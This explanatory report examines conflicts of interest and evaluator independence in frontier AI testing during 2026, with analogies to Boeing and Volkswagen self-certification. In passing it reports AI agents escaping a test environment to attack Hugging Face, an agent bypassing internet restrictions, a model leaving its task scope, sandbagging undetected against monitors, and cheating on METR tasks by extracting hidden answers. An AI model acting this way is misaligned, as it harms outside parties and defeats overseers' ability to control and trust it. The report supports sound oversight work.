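# Independence, incentives and conflicts of interest in frontier AI model testing

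## Who tests frontier models before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop and release them. Before a release, these developers test whether the new model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. The developers run most of these tests themselves. They also choose which outsiders may check the results, decide whether to release the model, and earn money when they do. Governments, customers and the public mostly cannot repeat the tests, so they have to trust the people who ran them.

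### From training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and publicly described enough of the preceding weeks to make it a useful case to follow.

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, which its staff can test long before release. Some tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do in a dangerous field. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the main formats. Software marks the model's answers to sets of questions against rubrics that experts wrote. The model also does practical exercises such as "capture the flag", where it has to find something hidden in a target computer system. Specialists probe the model by hand, and some studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

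Other tests look at how a model behaves when it is given work to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran a simulation with Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result of a capability test depends partly on elicitation, the work evaluators do to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When UK AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the larger budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this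 result and advises evaluators to report such scores as lower bounds. The same model can therefore look weaker or stronger depending on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which matters when a decision depends on whether the score crosses a threshold.

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes the usual two-stage procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams first check whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

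On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Each danger is rated separately. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is rated Critical for cybersecurity but High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes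 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Placing a model at one of these levels takes judgement as well as test scores. Anthropic has a threshold called CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. The judgement is Anthropic's own, and it may well be right, but another expert could weigh the same weaknesses differently.

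OpenAI's safeguards for Astra began with use by its own staff. The company encrypted the checkpoints, isolated the systems running the model, and monitored all of the model's tool use. It also introduced an alignment test before any internal use, to check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. For outside users, it added similar monitoring and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

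Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to the evaluation group Apollo Research in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. UK AISI found that in a minority of cases Astra took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the task's limits were explicit. In its industry analysis *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Futurum Group cites that finding as a reason for caution about the release.

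OpenAI then made the release decision itself, under its own framework. It published the model with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. The Astra card includes some unwelcome findings. For instance, when staff pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI has kept editing the card since launch. By 22 September it had corrected some health results after finding a misconfigured test, and had added more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

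### Who the testers are, and who picks them

Much of the testing remains inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. The developer hires and manages these testers, and they work under its safety framework. They know the systems better than outside testers can, which is why the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. But their employer also decides what happens to their findings.

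The best-known outside testers are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations, though developers give it free use of their models. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Transluce, a research non-profit, has also taken up evaluation. Apollo Research does related work but also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. According to its *Scheming research* page, it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

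None of these organisations can require a developer to give them access to a model. The developer invites them, and a contract sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements, which require evaluators to keep what they learn confidential and submit their publications for approval.

Commercial firms also test models under contract with the developer. The largest arrangement so far is Anthropic's with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating models, red-teaming them (attacking them to find flaws), assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Gray Swan is another such firm, as is Vals AI, which scores models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work.

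Government institutes have a different kind of authority because a state sets their mission and funds them. UK AISI began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It chooses which risks to examine and can draw on national-security expertise that a private evaluator lacks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards and does not regulate companies. OpenAI says it works with both institutes.

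A government institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal within a month. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law obliged either company to accept outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. UK AISI itself considers the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

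### Testing, reviewing, investigating and auditing

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, and a developer that mentions "independent assessment" could mean work of very different depth.

Evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. This produces new evidence, but only about one model in one set-up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the test settings.

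A reviewer of a developer's report judges whether the developer's own evidence supports its conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Review can be more practical than repeating the developer's tests. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its freely downloadable model gpt-oss could become after malicious retraining, few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat the experiment. OpenAI asked them to criticise its method instead, and changed the method in response. But reviewers depend on what the developer gives them, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a test's design will not catch mistakes that emerge only when someone runs it.

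The main example of an incident investigation is the inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) OpenAI had first offered two days and later invited the team back twice. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". This limits how much readers can rely on their findings.

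Auditing a company means checking its claims or practices against a stated standard. Very little work on frontier models meets that definition, because few such standards exist. Several evaluators have adopted one called AEF-1, but it covers evaluators' working conditions, such as time and conflicts of interest, not how developers should behave. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes borrowing from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. The developer would state its safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or falsify each one. This would at least establish in advance what counts as failure, but it would leave open who decides which claims the developer has to make.

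### How independence became a public matter in 2026

The Hugging Face breach spread a complaint from specialists to the public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test environment got out of it and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. Astra was not involved.

Apollo Research concluded that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, since it arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo was preparing to become such an evaluator at the time, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Its point about timing still holds, because a check at release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

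In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems, records and staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

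Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that in October it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of partners, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge and argued that the terms fell short of it.

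Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

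## Why developers have a conflict of interest, and what it does to testing time

The dispute over embedded evaluators is partly about whether a company can judge its own product fairly when it earns money from a favourable answer. People who doubt that it can say developers have a conflict of interest. The term has a fairly precise meaning, and a person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong.

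### What counts as a conflict of interest

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out a widely used definition of conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to influence a professional's judgements about a primary interest more than it should. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the patient's health in medicine or valid results in research. Secondary interests include income, promotion and reputation. Thompson accepted that secondary interests are legitimate, since doctors have to earn a living, but he wanted rules to keep them from dominating.

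When a developer decides whether to release a frontier model, the primary interest is an accurate judgement of how dangerous the release would be. The secondary interests include revenue, investment, a lead over rivals and the careers of everyone involved. Under Thompson's definition, a conflict of interest depends on the conditions under which people judge, so it exists even if every judgement is correct. Outsiders can therefore identify the conflict without knowing anyone's motives, which they usually cannot see.

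Thompson also suggested how to judge whether a conflict is serious. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable and the decision-maker has more discretion. It does more damage when many people depend on the judgement and nobody else reviews it. Frontier developers' conflicts are serious by most of these criteria. In April 2025, while preparing to release its o3 model, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 5.5 below its CB-2 threshold showed that such judgements leave the company a good deal of discretion.

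Conflicts of interest are easy to confuse with bias, fraud and incompetence. Bias is a slant in the judgement itself. A conflict can cause bias, but a tester with no stake in the result can also be biased, for example towards a method she invented. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, whereas a developer's safety team has a conflict even if it reports every result honestly. Incompetence is a lack of skill, which training can fix without changing the incentives.

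Incompetence and conflicts of interest can produce testing errors that look the same from outside. Conflicted testers might be expected to err towards release, and unskilled capability tests also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a clumsy tester usually gets less out of a model than a skilled one. If a developer's reassuring results later prove wrong, that alone does not establish that money was the cause.

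### Threats to a safety team's judgement

Accountants have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers have, because investors rely on auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's international code of ethics, lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. All five apply reasonably well to a developer's own safety team.

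The most obvious source of conflict is self-interest. The developer pays its safety staff, often partly in shares, so they and their colleagues gain financially from a successful release.

Self-review is the difficulty of judging work that you or your colleagues have done. When OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of the company's own tests. According to the models' system card, the group decided that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three tracked categories. The group may well have been right, but if the tests had been too weak, the reviewers could have noticed only by finding fault with their own company's methods.

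Advocacy means promoting an organisation's position to the point that objectivity suffers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it told customers the models had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet". On the same page, it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on an intelligence index at roughly half the cost. Staff who supply the safety claims for a launch announcement are helping to sell the product, even if they don't see that as their job.

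Familiarity is the sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship. Safety staff work every day with the people who trained the model and probably share many of their assumptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, lists protection against groupthink as one reason for them.

Intimidation covers any pressure that deters someone from judging objectively, including pressure from a launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can meet its deadline.

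An outside accountant who cannot reduce these threats to an acceptable level has to decline the work or end it. A safety team inside a developer has no equivalent. Its members can object and, if that fails, resign, but then the company loses the people who were most worried about the release.

### The argument against self-assessment

The case for discounting a developer's own assessment has four premises:

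1. The developer gains from releasing the model.
2. The developer controls the tests.
3. Outsiders cannot check the results.
4. Some of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people outside the company.

If all four hold, the developer has a reason to reach a reassuring conclusion, the means to reach it and little risk of exposure, and would bear only some of the consequences of being wrong. The conclusion may still be true, but a reassuring report from the developer gives outsiders less information than the same report would from someone with no stake in it.

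Suppose that one new model in ten is too dangerous to release, and that developers always report a safe model as safe. If a developer's process catches nine out of ten dangerous models, a model it reports as safe has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the process catches only half of them, the chance is about 5%. If it catches none, the chance stays at 10%, the same as with no report. Outsiders do not know the catch rate. A conflict of interest gives them reason to suspect that it is lower than the developer believes, but they cannot tell by how much.

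A developer gains from a release only if it goes well, and it could lose many customers if its model helped someone attack a hospital. But concern for reputation is an unreliable safeguard, because a delay is certain to cost money now, while harm from a release may never happen, or may come years later and be hard to trace to one company's model. Reputation probably protects people best against failures that are quick and visible.

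Liability is the better answer to the worry about harm to others, such as the Hugging Face breach, since a court can make the company pay for the harm. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users when California sued it in November 2026. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the very large harms that dangerous capability tests are meant to catch.

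Developers have a good reason to control the tests, since they know their models best. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the trade-off in giving outsiders more access. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read the answers miss things that evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can find. But deeper access lets outsiders work out details of the model's architecture or, in some cases, recover parts of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer can reasonably refuse to give that access to every group that asks. These are good reasons to let the developer run the most sensitive tests, but much weaker reasons to let it also set the deadline and decide what the results mean.

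Outsiders can still check some things. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. But METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions.

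*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews research on early audits and reports that many "external" assessments combine internal and external work. The developer often selects and pays the assessor and defines the scope. The paper cites work suggesting that this also shapes methods and timetables, favouring fast, quantitative techniques over slower investigations of how people use a system.

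Finally, many safety staff care a great deal about safety, and some took their jobs because of it. This is probably the main reason to expect a developer's tests to catch anything at all, and it makes deliberate deception less likely. But it matters only if these people have the power to delay a release. When OpenAI's testing windows became a public issue in 2025, people who clearly cared about safety still thought they had lost the argument about testing time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one current tester called the company's approach "reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that "they're all in a rush".

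*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" and blames incentives and organisation rather than incompetent individuals. This seems too strong. Much of its evidence concerns what happens after release. For example, attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025, and fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use. A fully independent evaluator who tested a model once before release would miss these problems too. They are a good reason to monitor models after release, but have little to do with who employs the tester.

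### How much time testers get

Outsiders cannot see most of the ways commercial pressure might affect a test. Testing time is an exception, because testers know how long they had and sometimes disclose it. If the conflict of interest matters in practice, one would expect competition to shorten testing even as models become more dangerous.

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, and that testing had become less thorough. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

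The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had not fully kept a commitment to test for misuse with specially retrained versions of its models, having done so only with older, less capable ones. In its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, OpenAI gave such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. A former technical employee also objected to testing a checkpoint while the model is still changing, because the public then gets a model that differs somewhat from the one tested.

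Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required the retraining tests. The point about automation is fair, because the length of a testing period doesn't show how much testing was done. Software can now do in hours what might have taken people weeks with GPT-4. But automation helps most with tests that already exist, and a more capable model may need new ones.

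Several outlets repeated the newspaper's account, but together their reports count as one piece of evidence. The newspaper's sources are unnamed, though eight is a fairly large number.

A similar complaint surfaced a year earlier. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The GPT-4o tests came up again in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that safety staff demanded more time and that Altman "personally overruled them".

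Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused OpenAI of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed in a private suit on behalf of a ChatGPT user, also alleges that OpenAI intentionally decided to "curtail safety testing". Both claims come from OpenAI's opponents and may rest partly on the same 2024 press reports, so they are weaker evidence than two independent claims would be.

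Evaluators' own reports are better evidence because the evaluators are named and describe the access they had. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Two months later, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools, and that it expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

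Anthropic, like OpenAI, has set short testing windows. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo Research raised the concern that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. An evaluator would struggle to settle that question in a week.

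The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the nearest thing to a standard, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 met that four-week mark, and a one-week window is a quarter of it. With one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing question sets and basic attacks, but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that failed. However, longer windows may delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so evaluators can end up testing something different from what the public gets.

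The number of people matters as well as the number of days, and evaluators rarely publish both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two projects carried out inside developers in 2026. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic, or about 15 working days. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 days of work in total. Neither project was a pre-release test of a model.

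| Model or exercise | Who did the work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months | The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's own staff | One week (alleged) | Fox Business, on Florida's suit |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 (April 2025) | Staff and outside groups | "Days" | The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times |
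| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week each | *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| Work inside Anthropic (2026) | One METR evaluator | Three weeks, about 15 tester-days | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
| Hugging Face investigation (2026) | METR and Redwood Research | Six days, at most 18 tester-days | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |

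These figures do not show a steady decline. METR had four times as long to test GPT-5 as it had for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. The rows also cover different testers doing different jobs, and the largest contrast, six months against a few days, depends on one newspaper's sources. The evidence is stronger that testing windows of about a week were common at two leading developers in 2025, and that the developer chose the length each time.

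Public information about testing time is worse for the models released in 2026. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI gave METR but not how long METR had to test the model. OpenAI called its own evaluation period the most extensive yet but did not say how many days it lasted, so readers cannot compare it with the six months for GPT-4.

More time would have solved only some of the problems METR had in testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond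 what METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR concluded that none of its figures was robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A longer window might have let METR build better tasks, but METR said it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to check whether the model was learning to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors.

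### OpenAI's pauses and the release it cancelled

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, which is evidence that developers don't always put commercial interest first. After the Hugging Face breach, it took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability.

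On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported the decision, citing The Wall Street Journal, and IT Pro also reported the reason.

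The cancelled release is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a planned product because its own tests found a problem, a decision that would need explaining if in-house testing were only for show.

These decisions, however, came in the months after a breach had made OpenAI's safety practices a public issue, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. They are what one would expect if reputation works as a check, but they are weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act with nobody watching. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart the training it had paused in August. The decisions may have set its business back only modestly, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders can see when a company cancels a release, but they mostly cannot see the cases where staff raised a similar concern and the release went ahead, so they cannot tell how often the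 safety team's concerns stop a release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face breach to a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, which is essentially the conflict-of-interest argument as a legal claim. Bonta makes the allegations "on information and belief", meaning that he believes them but does not know them at first hand.

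The state's main complaint about testing is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, not that it tested them too briefly. Bonta claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models. Taken alone, that is a weak objection, because evaluators need a model without safeguards to find out how much it can do, and METR received one for this purpose. The serious allegation is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without containing or watching the models well enough. If that is true, giving testers more weeks in the same environment could have increased the risk.

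Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would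 total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. But the court could count violations differently, and surrendering profits could cost OpenAI far more. How much liability changes a developer's incentives will depend on details like these.

California had some financial reason not to sue OpenAI. AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That financial interest makes it harder to dismiss the suit as hostility to the industry.

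OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to pick on OpenAI for a problem that all the major labs have recognised, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. The labs probably do all have this problem, but the cause could be a technical difficulty that nobody yet knows how to solve or a shared incentive to move faster than their containment allows.

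No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit became public. The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Pusateri describes the company's effort as extensive and transparent, while Bonta says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes forward, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might show how much testing time its safety teams asked for and how much they got.

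## Manufacturers that certified themselves: the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen diesels

In two older industries, investigators have already read the kind of internal records that California might obtain from OpenAI through its suit. Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX, two of which then crashed, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests.

Under self-certification, a manufacturer decides from its own tests that its product meets a standard, and a public authority accepts the decision with little checking. Neither Boeing nor Volkswagen was completely free to do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the certificate for Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing's staff made most of the judgements behind it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified Volkswagen's cars largely on the company's test results, though it could repeat the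 tests. Frontier AI developers have more freedom than either company did, because they also write the standard.

These cases show two ways self-certification can fail. Boeing staff under commercial pressure kept important facts from the regulator, often without breaking any rule, while Volkswagen cheated on purpose. The cases can't show how often self-certification fails, because people remember them for having gone badly.

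### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

US law requires the FAA to certify every new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The agency has never had enough staff to check each part itself, and for more than fifty years it has delegated some of the work. Under a programme it created in 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside the manufacturer. Members of that unit, whom the FAA then called authorised representatives, check designs on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer still employs and pays them, and decides on their promotion.

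The fullest account of how this worked for the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and they are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records. According to the report, the FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. While Boeing was still changing the design, its share rose to 79 of 91 tasks (87%) by November 2016, four months before certification.

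Delegation has a good record in general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities under an independent chair, noted in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate, and that US airlines had suffered only one passenger death in more than ten years. It concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. For the MAX, however, the FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and some of its engineers knew little about key technical parts of the aircraft.

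### What MCAS did, and how it grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with the older models. MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a measurement of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

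On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing from $200 million to almost $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training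 impact". One of the authorised representatives, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed turns. In March 2016, two senior managers on the MAX programme approved a redesign that extended it to low speeds, because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour close to a stall. The redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

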